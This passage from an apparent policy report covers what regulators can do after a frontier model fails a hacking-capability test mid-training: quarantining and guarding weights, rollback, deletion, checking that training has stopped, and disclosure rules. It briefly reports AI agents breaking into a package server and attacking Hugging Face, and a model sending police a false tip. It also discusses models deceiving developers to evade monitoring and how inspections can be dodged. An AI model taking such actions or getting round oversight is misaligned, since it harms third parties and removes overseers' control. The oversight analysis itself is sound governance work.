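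An authority can ask for this kind of comparison before it approves a rollback. Two five-day reruns on 1,000 chips each, one with the suspected cause and one without, would cost $480,000, or 1% of the cost of returning to day 50. Results from small runs don't always hold for large ones, so a clear difference would support the company's explanation without proving it. The licence should also require a dated log of every change to data, tasks and rewards, because without it nobody would know which change to test.

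### Putting the weights in quarantine

The day-60 weights need guarding whether or not the company rolls back to an earlier checkpoint. Quarantine starts with an inventory of every copy. Copies turn up in backups, on evaluation machines and with outside testers, and some have been compressed to save memory or fine-tuned under other names. Staff can search for exact duplicates by comparing the files' digital fingerprints, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so they also need records of who copied or altered what. OpenAI initially missed one such checkpoint in its July shutdown.

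The company then encrypts the remaining copies, and nobody should hold the whole key. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key among several people. Suppose the key is the number 42. A computer draws a line that starts at 42 and rises by 5 at each step, then gives one person the first point (47), another the second (52) and a third the third (57). Any two of them can redraw the line and find where it starts. One person alone can't, because a line from any starting number could pass through that person's point. A more complicated curve can require four points out of five. If the company and the authority each held two points and an outside custodian held one, neither the company nor the authority could unlock the weights without the other.

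Encryption protects the files only while nobody is running the model. Investigators have to decrypt the model to study it, and whoever controls the machine they use could copy it then. The stricter controls OpenAI listed for Astra in August included isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, sandboxed execution and stronger encryption of the weights. The authority could also limit how much data leaves the machine. If the machine can send out only 1 gigabyte of test results a day, a thief would need more than five years to extract 2 terabytes, or well over a year after compressing the model to a quarter of its size.

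A short access list should name each person, the reason for access and the date it ends. Logs of every decryption and test should be kept on a separate system that the model can't reach, because agents that can take over a package server, as OpenAI's did in July, might also rewrite their own records.

### How much security is enough

RAND, an American research institute, published a scale of five security levels for model weights in 2024. Each level describes the strongest attacker that its defences should stop.

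| Level | Attackers it should stop | Failed model it could suit |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None |
| SL2 | Skilled individuals making opportunistic attempts | A false alarm, or a model well below the dangerous level |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and company insiders | One that helps novices make known weapons |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | One that helps design new weapons, or breaks into hardened systems unaided |
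| SL5 | The top-priority operations of those states | One that could shift the military balance |

The last column is a suggestion, and companies have set their thresholds differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for precautions against opportunistic theft when a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. That is closer to SL2, but SL3 seems wiser, because terrorists could buy stolen weights from criminals. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to create new weapons, or automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". It presents this as advice for the whole industry and does not promise to follow it if other companies don't.

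The right level also depends on what the thief could do with the weights. Criminals who stole the day-60 checkpoint would probably use it largely as is, but a state could spend the remaining $192 million to finish the training. To protect against states, the authority should therefore choose a level that suits the model expected on day 100, even if the run never resumes.

No company can rebuild its security quickly after a failed test. RAND's researchers expected that reaching SL5 would take years and require help from national security agencies. But quarantine makes a model easier to secure, because a model that serves no customers needs no internet connection. Encrypted drives in a guarded vault can resist attackers capable of breaching a working data centre, at least until someone removes the drives to run a test.

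### Who should keep them

Leaving the weights with the developer is simplest, because nobody has to move 2 terabytes of dangerous data, but the developer also has the strongest reason to use the model secretly. If a security failure caused the pause, keeping the weights in the same building is hard to justify.

A third party, such as a specialist storage company, has no product to finish, but it may have less experience with models than the developer, and it depends on fees from the companies whose weights it guards. The split key avoids much of this difficulty because an outside custodian can hold a share without handling the model.

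Governments have guarded vaults, staff with security clearances and experience of protecting nuclear secrets. Emergency powers in a model bill might also let officials seize weights from a company that refuses to secure them. But a state might misuse a collection of the country's most dangerous models. A model might be there because it was exceptionally good at breaking into computers, an ability that intelligence agencies want. A single store would also attract foreign spy services.

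Governments have failed to keep dangerous code secure before. The US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret so it could exploit it. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's attack code, and a month later the WannaCry attack used that code to infect more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. *Certified Safe* recommends that an AI regulator build up its own information and personnel security before it takes on its role, and a regulator that held weights would need far more of both.

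By default, the developer should probably store the encrypted weights, while the developer, the authority and an outsider each hold shares of the key. The state should take physical custody only when the developer can't reach the required security level or has broken the quarantine. Even then, the law should bar the state from running the model for anything except safety tests, and the developer should keep its shares of the key.

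### When to destroy them

Deleting surplus copies of the weights is an easy choice. If 20 copies are stored in 20 places, each with an independent 1% chance of theft in a year, the chance that at least one is stolen is 18%. Keeping only two copies cuts that chance to 2% and loses no evidence, provided that the surviving copies are complete and the company has kept its records of where the others were.

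Once the last copy of the weights is destroyed, investigators can no longer check the company's explanation of the failure, and people whom the model harmed lose evidence for a lawsuit. Safety researchers also lose a real example of a dangerous model on which to try new tests and defences. The authority can delete the weights later, so it has good reason to wait while the risk of theft is low.

The authority can roughly estimate the risk of keeping the weights in dollars. Suppose a thief has a 2% chance a year of getting the weights out of quarantine, and a theft has a 10% chance of leading to $10 billion of harm. The expected harm from keeping the weights is then $20 million a year. If the run might still resume, the weights are probably worth keeping because they could save the company $288 million of retraining. If the authority has ended the run for good and the weights are worth only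 $5 million a year to researchers, it should delete them. Better security could reverse that decision, since lowering the theft risk to 0.2% a year would reduce the expected harm to $2 million a year.

The danger from a stolen model also declines over time. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that models with publicly available weights lag six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, destroying the old one no longer protects anyone. A review every six months would let the authority notice when this has happened.

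The US Federal Trade Commission has already made companies delete algorithms. In 2021, it gave Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, 90 days to destroy the facial recognition models the company had developed with its users' photos. In 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms built with data that its diet app had collected from children without their parents' permission. The commission also alleged that Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had falsely accused customers while using facial recognition to look for shoplifters. Its 2023 order banned the chain from using the technology for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms derived from them, and to tell other companies that had received the data to delete it.

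These precedents support deletion as a penalty better than deletion as a precaution. Everalbum and WW had to delete models because they had misused the data, whether or not the models were dangerous. The same reasoning would apply to a company that trained without a licence or hid a failed test, since it should not keep what it gained by breaking the rules. It would not apply to a company that followed every condition and found a dangerous ability, so the authority would need a separate power to order deletion based on danger. Rite Aid is a closer precedent for that power, because its system had allegedly hurt people. But all three companies settled, so no court decided how far the commission could go over a company's objection.

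### What no remedy recovers

After deleting the weights, the company would still have its data, RL tasks and settings, and could train a similar model again. If better techniques and cheaper chips halved the cost each year, the $288 million of training would cost $72 million after two years. An order could restrict the tasks that produced the ability, but the staff would still remember them, and an engineer can explain to a new employer in one sentence which tasks made the model good at hacking.

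Deleting the weights also leaves the model's output in the company's products and in other models trained on that output. The authority can have the company review the code the model wrote and test those other models. If someone has already stolen a copy of the weights, the authority can only warn the likely victims and help them fix the flaws the model could exploit.

### Choosing among the three

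Because quarantine keeps the other choices open, it should come first. An authority could apply the remedies in this order:

1. **Quarantine the failed checkpoint and its descendants within hours.** Once the inventory is complete, delete all but two copies of each and choose the security level by what a thief could make of the model.
2. **Order a rollback only if the company can show what to change.** It needs a likely cause in the data, tasks or rewards, a checkpoint from before that cause that passes the same tests with equally good elicitation, and a plan for a rerun without either the cause or the failed model's output.
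3. **Destroy the last copies only after the investigation and any appeal.** Deletion is then justified if nobody can keep the weights at the right security level, if the expected harm from theft exceeds the value of keeping them, or if the company trained the model unlawfully.

In the invented run, the hacking score has been rising steadily and no single change explains it, so a rollback would waste $48 million. The authority should quarantine the day-60 weights and use the restart case to decide whether training can continue from them. If the company instead traced the jump to a batch of RL tasks introduced on day 52, and the day-50 checkpoint passed, it could resume from that checkpoint without those tasks.

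## Checking that training has stopped

After a pause order, the authority learns most of what happens next from the company it has just stopped. Even an honest company can be wrong. In July, OpenAI initially missed a checkpoint when it shut down a family of models. The authority therefore needs its own evidence for four claims:

1. The paused run has stopped.
2. Nobody is continuing it on other chips.
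3. The weights are where the company says they are.
4. The test results that the company reported came from the real checkpoint.

| Method | What it observes | What it helps to show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | Machines, screens and staff at one site | The run has stopped, and the weights are in the stated place | Activity at other sites |
| Cloud providers' records | Who rented how many chips, where and when | Nobody has moved the run to rented chips | What the chips computed |
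| Power and network measurements | How hard a site is working | The run has stopped | Which model is running, if the site stays busy |
| Signed training logs | The company's own record of each step | When the run ended, and which checkpoint it produced | Work that nobody logged |
| Chip-based reporting | Whether a chip is busy, or what is in its memory | The run has stopped here and elsewhere | Activity on chips outside the scheme |
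| Recomputing samples of the run | Whether the logged data and settings lead to the saved checkpoint | The tests used the real checkpoint | Other runs, or copies of the weights |

### Inspectors, meters and bills

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at operating nuclear plants. An AI inspector at a data centre could watch the operators stop the run, look at the scheduler (the program that assigns chips to jobs) and ask why some machines were still busy. Anthropic has promised a voluntary version of this. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the September essay in which Dario Amodei committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. But an inspector at one site can't see what happens at another, and mostly sees what the company's own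 software displays.

Electricity use is harder to hide. Suppose, for illustration, that each chip in the invented run draws 1.5 kilowatts while training and 0.4 when idle, including its share of the cooling. The site's consumption would fall from 150 megawatts to 40 when the run stopped. If a tenth of the chips carried on, it would be 51. The electricity company could supply these readings without anyone entering the building or learning about the model. Network equipment gives similar evidence, because chips exchange large amounts of data throughout pretraining and that traffic disappears when pretraining stops.

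Both measurements work only if the chips go idle. In the earlier example, a company could cut the cost of a two-week pause from $67 million to $20 million by moving its chips to other work, but the meter would then stay near 150 megawatts whether or not training had stopped. This makes the cheaper pause harder to check. The authority could compromise by letting the company reuse chips where inspectors can examine the jobs and requiring it to switch off the rest.

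Cloud providers' bills show whether a company has moved a large run to rented chips. Finishing the invented run would take 96 million chip-hours and cost $192 million, so a customer who suddenly rented that much would stand out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that auditors receive detailed, anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres. Bills are much less useful for catching a short burst of RL, because five days on 5,000 chips would cost only $1.2 million, which could look like ordinary business.

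### Shavit's scheme

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for governments to check what large numbers of AI chips have been doing without seeing a company's data or models. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.) The scheme works as follows:

1. Governments keep a register of who owns each advanced AI chip, starting at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make such chips.
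2. At random moments, software built into each chip briefly freezes it and copies the part of the model in its memory. The company stores this snapshot. A digital fingerprint of it goes somewhere the company can't alter, either on the chip or on a server that the inspectors trust.
3. The company keeps a transcript of every run, made up of the settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and checkpoints saved along the way.
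4. Inspectors choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and collect the fingerprints.
5. For each fingerprint, the company supplies the transcript of the run that produced it. On an isolated cluster that both sides trust, software reruns short sections of the training and checks that each one ends close to the next saved checkpoint.
6. Software on the same cluster checks the transcript against the rules, for example on how much computation the run used or how well the model scores on a test.

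The scheme shows that a forbidden run did not happen by accounting for what a random sample of chips did instead. During a pause, inspectors would look for snapshots taken after the order that either match the paused run or have no explanation.

Sampling keeps the number of inspections low. Suppose a share u of the company's chips secretly continues the run for t days, and each chip takes an average of f snapshots a day. A randomly chosen chip then holds an incriminating snapshot with probability u(1 − e^(−ft)). To catch the company with probability p, in a simplified version of Shavit's formula, inspectors must examine this many chips:

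n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − u(1 − e^(−ft)))

Shavit's examples assume one snapshot every ten days. If 10,000 of the company's 100,000 chips kept training throughout a 14-day pause, inspectors who examined 30 random chips at the end would have a 90% chance of detecting it. If only 1,000 kept training, inspectors would need to examine 305 for the same chance. To detect the 10,000 after a single day, they would need to examine 241, because few chips would have taken a snapshot yet. Shavit's examples aim to catch a run within 30 days of its end, so a licence that relied on this method for short pauses would need more frequent snapshots, which would slow the chips somewhat.

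Shavit presented the scheme as a design with unsolved problems. Nobody had proved that a company couldn't fake a transcript that passed the checks, and researchers had already defeated earlier versions of the rerunning test. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, which the built-in software can't reliably distinguish from training, so some chips would have to be exempt. Many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features.

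### What has followed

Later proposals would let an authority control chips as well as monitor them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a chip register, checks on buyers, and hardware that limits computation or runs only with a valid licence. An authority could then back up a pause order by refusing to renew the chips' licences. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of these mechanisms, particularly those that need hardware changes, are not ready to use.

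*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a simpler method, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips. If a chip doesn't answer in time, it may be busy with training that the company has not reported. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is computing. This could confirm that a site is idle, but like a power meter it would help little once the chips had other work.

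Some of the technology for locating chips exists. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built optional software that estimates where a chip is from the delay in its messages to Nvidia's servers. This could help regulators keep a chip register accurate, but they can't tell from a chip's location what the chip is computing. No regulator appears to have used any of these hardware methods to verify a pause.

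### Why reinforcement learning is harder to detect

Pretraining is easy to recognise, because tens of thousands of chips work in step for weeks. In reinforcement learning (RL), much of the computation goes into having the model attempt tasks, and the chips do the same work when the model answers a customer. In both cases they draw similar power and exchange far less data with one another than in pretraining. RL differs afterwards, when the training software adjusts the weights. With a power meter, inspectors can easily distinguish pretraining from idleness, but they may be unable to distinguish RL from ordinary use.

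Inspectors can get better evidence from the model's weights, which RL changes and ordinary use does not. Shavit suggests that snapshots of the weights could be used to verify ordinary use in much the same way as training. If every snapshot from a group of chips matched the frozen day-60 checkpoint, inspectors would have good evidence that those chips were only running the model. However, the pause order also permits some fine-tuning for safety work, so inspectors would have to match each altered copy to a job on the permitted list.

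RL runs are also harder to verify by repeating parts of them. In pretraining, the company can commit to its data and settings at the start, before it knows what the weights will become, which makes it difficult to invent a false history later. In RL, the model generates much of its own training data during the run, and Shavit saw no obvious way to extend the method to this. If the company stores every attempt and its score, inspectors can still check that this data produces the recorded change in the weights. They will find it harder to check that the attempts came from the tasks the company named, because a model rarely attempts a task the same way twice.

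### Why nobody can prove that no copy exists

Inspectors can check that a copy of the weights is secure by examining the vault, the encryption, the access list and the logs. They would have to examine every place where another copy could be to prove that none exists. The weights from the invented run take up about 2 terabytes, which fits on a single drive.

Nuclear inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing what is left and comparing it with the records. This method wouldn't reveal a copied file, because copying leaves the original intact. Shavit accepts that people could copy a trained model's weights without being detected, and that the scheme can't prevent this.

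Inspectors can still rule out some of the ways a copy of the model could have left. If complete network records show that only 100 gigabytes left the cluster during the whole run, nobody sent a 2-terabyte file over the network. Such records are useful only if the company began keeping them before the run, and they don't cover drives that someone carried out of the building. Because the company can't know for certain that no copy exists, the authority should ask it which systems it searched, how it searched them and what it found, rather than ask for a sworn statement that there are no copies.

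A company that wants to find problems can still miss them if its search is too narrow. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for cases in which its models had hacked real systems during tests. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. In August, while assembling files for METR, an outside organization, staff found a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely and found nothing else of similar severity.

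### Linking a test result to a checkpoint

A company could report a score from the wrong file, by mistake or on purpose. To guard against this at almost no cost, the licence could require the company to send the authority a fingerprint of each checkpoint as soon as it saves one. Before a retest, an inspector would compute the fingerprint of the file on the test machine, check that it matches the one on record, and watch engineers load the model.

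The training log needs similar protection. The company can sign each entry digitally and include a fingerprint of the previous entry, so that anyone who changed an old entry would have to change all the later ones too. If the authority holds a recent fingerprint, it will notice the change.

A matching fingerprint shows that the file has not changed since the company recorded the fingerprint. To check that the file came from the training run, inspectors can restart training from the previous checkpoint and see whether they get nearly the same weights. In the invented run, repeating one hour of training would cost $200,000 and take 100 hours on an isolated cluster of 1,000 chips, which is feasible during a two-week pause.

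Checking the whole history takes much longer. If the company saved a checkpoint every hour, the first 60 days contain 1,440 sections. If it had falsified a tenth of them, inspectors would need to repeat 22 random sections for a 90% chance of hitting at least one false section. That would cost $4.4 million and occupy the 1,000 chips for three months. The company would also have to store all the checkpoints, at about $400,000 a month.

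Remote testing provides weaker evidence about which model the testers used. Testers who connect to a model on the company's machines through an API see its answers but normally have to trust the company about which weights produced them. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of API access.

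Even with the right checkpoint, the authority may be unable to determine what the model can do. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5, an earlier model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

### How much METR could establish

METR's reviews of Anthropic's safety claims are the best recent evidence of how much an outsider can learn about an AI company, although none of them concerned a pause order. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues at length about the danger from misaligned models. One of its main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

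METR published its review of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

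Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version of its report. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication.

METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to avoid helping other developers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought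 the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. Because of the redactions, the public cannot check much of the reasoning behind these conclusions. A regulator would need the full evidence even if the public could not have it.

Access varied between reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided internal materials, written answers and interviews with staff. For a March 2026 review, METR (2026) saw passages that the company had removed from the public report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. The October reviewers had one document. METR has also tested a shared process with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part voluntarily, and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that the companies had redacted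 nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. A licence should set the inspectors' access before the run, because the company has more reason to limit it after a failed test.

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. These ties matter less for comparing a fingerprint than for judging a restart case. The lack of authority matters for both, since a company could end a voluntary arrangement during a dispute.

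Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, thinks it is too early to talk about verification. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that AI companies don't usually make standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. These are much weaker objections to checking that a particular training run stopped at a particular hour, as long as the licence defines "stopped".

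### Inspectors, clearances and borders

Verification might not need many inspectors. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could check enough of ten million chips worldwide to detect runs of 10^25 operations. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. Shavit assumed that each inspector checks 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day. At that rate, one inspector could examine the 30-chip sample in eight working days, and eight inspectors could examine the 305-chip sample in ten. These figures all depend on chips that take snapshots.

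Skilled inspectors would be harder to find, since most of the expertise is in industry. They would have to read a scheduler's records, tell safety fine-tuning from forbidden RL and notice when part of a log was missing. Shavit suggests that companies and non-profits practise inspections together before any law requires them. The authority could also use these practice inspections to train its staff.

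Some inspectors would need security clearances, which can take months, so the authority should arrange them before the training run begins. Hackers can also target inspectors. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Inspectors, like outside testers, should work on the company's isolated machines and take away only results and fingerprints, to limit the damage from such attacks.

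A national authority has no power to enter a data centre in another country, so it can require the developer to name every site before training begins and to use only sites whose owners and governments accept inspections. If a government won't admit inspectors, Shavit suggests that the operator could remove the storage drives and send selected chips to a neutral site. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that an international agency eventually monitor national rules, and that countries without approved rules be stopped from importing advanced chips. The paper says that building such institutions may take years or decades.

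When a developer rents chips, the cloud company has the best records but may have agreed by contract to keep them confidential. If the developer rents through a reseller, it may also be unclear who the customer is. The licence could require the developer to use only providers that agree to report the developer's chip-hours and to stop its jobs when the authority orders it.

### Checks for a short pause and a long one

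A company that secretly keeps training on some of its chips gains little in two weeks. If 10,000 chips kept working on the invented run for 14 days, they would do as much computation as the full cluster does in 1.4 days. At the run's usual rate of improvement, that would add about 1.2 points to the hacking score. Over a six-month pause, the same chips would do 18 days of the full cluster's work and raise the score from 45% to about 61%, past the 55% alarm level. Checks during a long pause therefore have to detect much smaller violations.

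| What the authority checks | Minimum for a two-week pause | Stronger set for a pause of several months |
|---|---|---|
| The run has stopped | An inspector watches the shutdown, and the company sends power readings and scheduler records every day | Inspectors stay on site, and unused machines remain switched off under seals |
| Nobody is continuing it elsewhere | The company lists all its clusters and current jobs, cloud providers report its chip-hours, and inspectors visit a few sites unannounced | Inspectors examine random chips every month, including those abroad, and review the logs of all RL runs |
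| The weights are in the stated place | The company signs an inventory, and inspectors check the vault and a sample of other storage systems | An outside team searches every system that has held the weights and reviews the network records |
| The test results came from the real checkpoint | An inspector matches the fingerprint before the retest and has the last hour of training repeated | Inspectors also have random sections of the whole run repeated |

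Everything in the two-week column is possible with existing equipment, as long as the licence required fingerprints, logs and frequent checkpoints from the first day of the run. Inspections depend on what searches the law allows, and tips from staff, who may notice a hidden run first, depend on protection for whistleblowers.

Monthly inspections for a long pause would be fairly cheap if chips took snapshots. Inspectors would need to examine about 242 chips a month, which three people could do, to have a 90% chance each month of catching 1,000 chips that were still training. Without snapshots, inspectors can examine only the jobs running when they visit and the records the company has kept. Seals on idle machines then matter more, even though the company loses income it could earn by using those chips for other work.

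Inspectors may find a busy cluster or an extra copy of the weights that the company can't immediately explain. The company should stop the job or lock up the copy at once, and then have about a day to account for it. Shavit compares refusing verification to refusing a financial audit, which is a sign of guilt. An honest mistake deserves a milder response. If a company itself reports a forgotten checkpoint, the authority should require a wider search but reserve its heaviest penalties for concealment.

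## What the developer must disclose

An inspector can confirm that a score came from a particular checkpoint only if the authority knows the score exists. The developer learns of a failed evaluation before anyone else, and if the model is unreleased, nobody else may ever find out. A licence therefore needs to require the developer to report failed evaluations, with deadlines short enough for a training run that has 40 days left.

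### What the authority needs, and when

The first notice should be brief, because the engineers who could write a long one are busy containing the model. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, suggest that where a full report would interfere with the response, the law could ask for a simple notice first and the details later. A licence might set these deadlines:

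| Deadline | What the company sends | What the authority uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours after the first alarm | The checkpoint's fingerprint, the test and score, the tools and networks the model can reach, and what staff have shut off | Judging whether containment is good enough |
| 24 hours after the first alarm | A list of copies, fine-tuned versions and sibling runs, the access records for the weights, and any outsiders who may have suffered harm | Widening the containment and warning victims |
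| 24 hours after a pause order | Test methods, token budgets and full transcripts, including those of discarded attempts | Deciding whether to confirm the order within its first 72 hours |
| 7 days after a pause order | The original and revised forecasts, the log of changes to the run, and any internal dissent | Preparing to judge the restart case |

Raw results matter because a summary can hide a near miss. If the model completed nine of the ten steps of an attack, the company's table may record the attack as failed, while the transcript shows how close the model came. Records of discarded attempts show whether the company ran the test five times and reported only the lowest score.

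If the model has escaped or attacked someone, the authority also needs to know how alarming its behaviour was. Arnold and Llerena list questions that OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack left open, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, whether staff had seen similar behaviour before, and how the company planned to restart.

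Internal dissent is the hardest item to collect. In June, on-call staff at OpenAI advised that the evaluation could continue, and a regulator would want to know whether anyone disagreed. But employees who expect officials to read their objections may stop writing them down. The licence could instead require each senior tester to sign or decline to sign the result, and let anyone who declines send an explanation directly to the authority.

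The deadlines also need a clear starting point. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A deadline that runs from detection would not have shortened the first two months, so the licence needs separate rules on monitoring. For a test result, the deadline should run from when the software records the score, so the company can't delay its report by debating what the score means.

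### What the law requires now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal website, three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a theft of weights that leads to an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

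New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's code of practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to comply with the AI Act, sets deadlines according to the harm done.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has reason to believe an incident occurred | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
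| Urgent deadline | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Must the company report a failed test during training if nobody was harmed? | No, unless the model deceived its developer as described above | No, with the same exception | No |
| Where the result might appear later | A summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The same | A report on the model, due before release |

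Summaries of internal use are a poor substitute for reporting promptly. If the company in the hypothetical run sent its last summary on day 50, the next would be due around day 140, long after training ended. The summaries also cover only assessments of internal use, so they might omit a checkpoint that the company tested but never used internally.

California's usual deadline of 15 days after the failed test would be too slow even if it applied. By then, on day 75, the company would have spent another $72 million and the model's hacking score would have risen from 45% to about 58%. New York's 72-hour deadline would be much better. But neither state requires much detail in the report. New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. New York's new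 AI office can add to these requirements by regulation, so it could require test records without a new statute.

The original RAISE Act, as recorded in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), was broader. It covered a critical failure of technical controls, or a model acting without a user's request, if the event gave evidence of increased risk. It also required developers to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The governor signed the narrower version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than four months later, and the original wording would arguably have covered that attack.

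The attack exposed the same gap in California. State officials said it fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, although OpenAI notified the EU. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported in August that the company had asked the state to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. But OpenAI's proposal concerned conduct that could break through a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, so it might still not cover a model that only scored too high on a test.

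Illinois will also require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Democrats. The law takes effect in January 2027 and requires independent audits from 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). It uses the same definition of an incident, so a failed test alone would not trigger a report there either.

No federal law sets a general duty to disclose. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found that a company which discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless there is a data breach, harm to consumers, an effect on investors or a rule for its industry. In October, a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately and began designing a process for doing so. That month, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA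 published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises its operator's controls, and a "near-miss" as an event that risked becoming one.

These definitions improve on the state laws because they apply during training and don't require harm to outsiders. They still don't clearly cover a failed capability test. When testers tell a model to break into a practice network and it succeeds, the model has done what they asked. A licence needs a separate duty to report results that cross the alarm level or don't allow the developer to rule out a danger.

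### Who else should know

A report to the regulator can contain almost everything, but other audiences need less.

**Other governments** need to know if a model may have reached systems in their countries or if someone may have stolen its weights. Their countries may also host sibling runs. The version of SB 53's reporting rules on Counsel Stack lets California share incident reports with the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries of internal use, where a failed test is more likely to appear. New York can share both. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act lets the EU share confidential information with other countries under an agreement, and argue that the United States and its allies should do the same. The authority could make such agreements in advance so that it can send a warning the same day, without the transcripts.

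**Competitors** need enough information to test their own models. The authority could tell them which ability appeared, what kind of test revealed it and which safeguard failed, but withhold the training tasks that produced the ability. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already have an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", but found the details of how they use it unclear. A warning from the authority would be more dependable than relying on this agreement and carry less antitrust risk.

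The public needs to know that the authority acted, and broadly why. Current law provides much less. CalMatters (2025) reported that Californians can't get incident reports through public records requests, and even the versions shared with legislators may omit what companies call trade secrets. California must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027, and New York from 2028. There are so few frontier developers that officials would have to remove nearly every useful detail to keep a company anonymous.

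Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe SB 53 in *Trust but Verify* (2026) as a way to gather evidence for later policy. They think California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

### Why a company might test less

A duty to report bad results gives companies a reason to avoid finding them. In the invented run, suppose the company thinks a thorough test on day 60 has a 30% chance of leading to a two-week pause. The pause would cost $67.2 million in idle chips, so the test has an expected cost of about $20 million. A weaker test that missed half of the failures would cut that by about $10 million, without the company having to hide any results.

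Arnold and Llerena warn that when a risk assessment triggers a developer's duties, a company can skip the assessment or do it badly if the law sets no minimum for it. The usual remedies each address a different part of this problem.

Making tests mandatory stops a company from skipping them, and the licence can fix the tasks, token budgets and dates before the run begins. But a company can follow a test plan exactly and still put little effort into elicitation.

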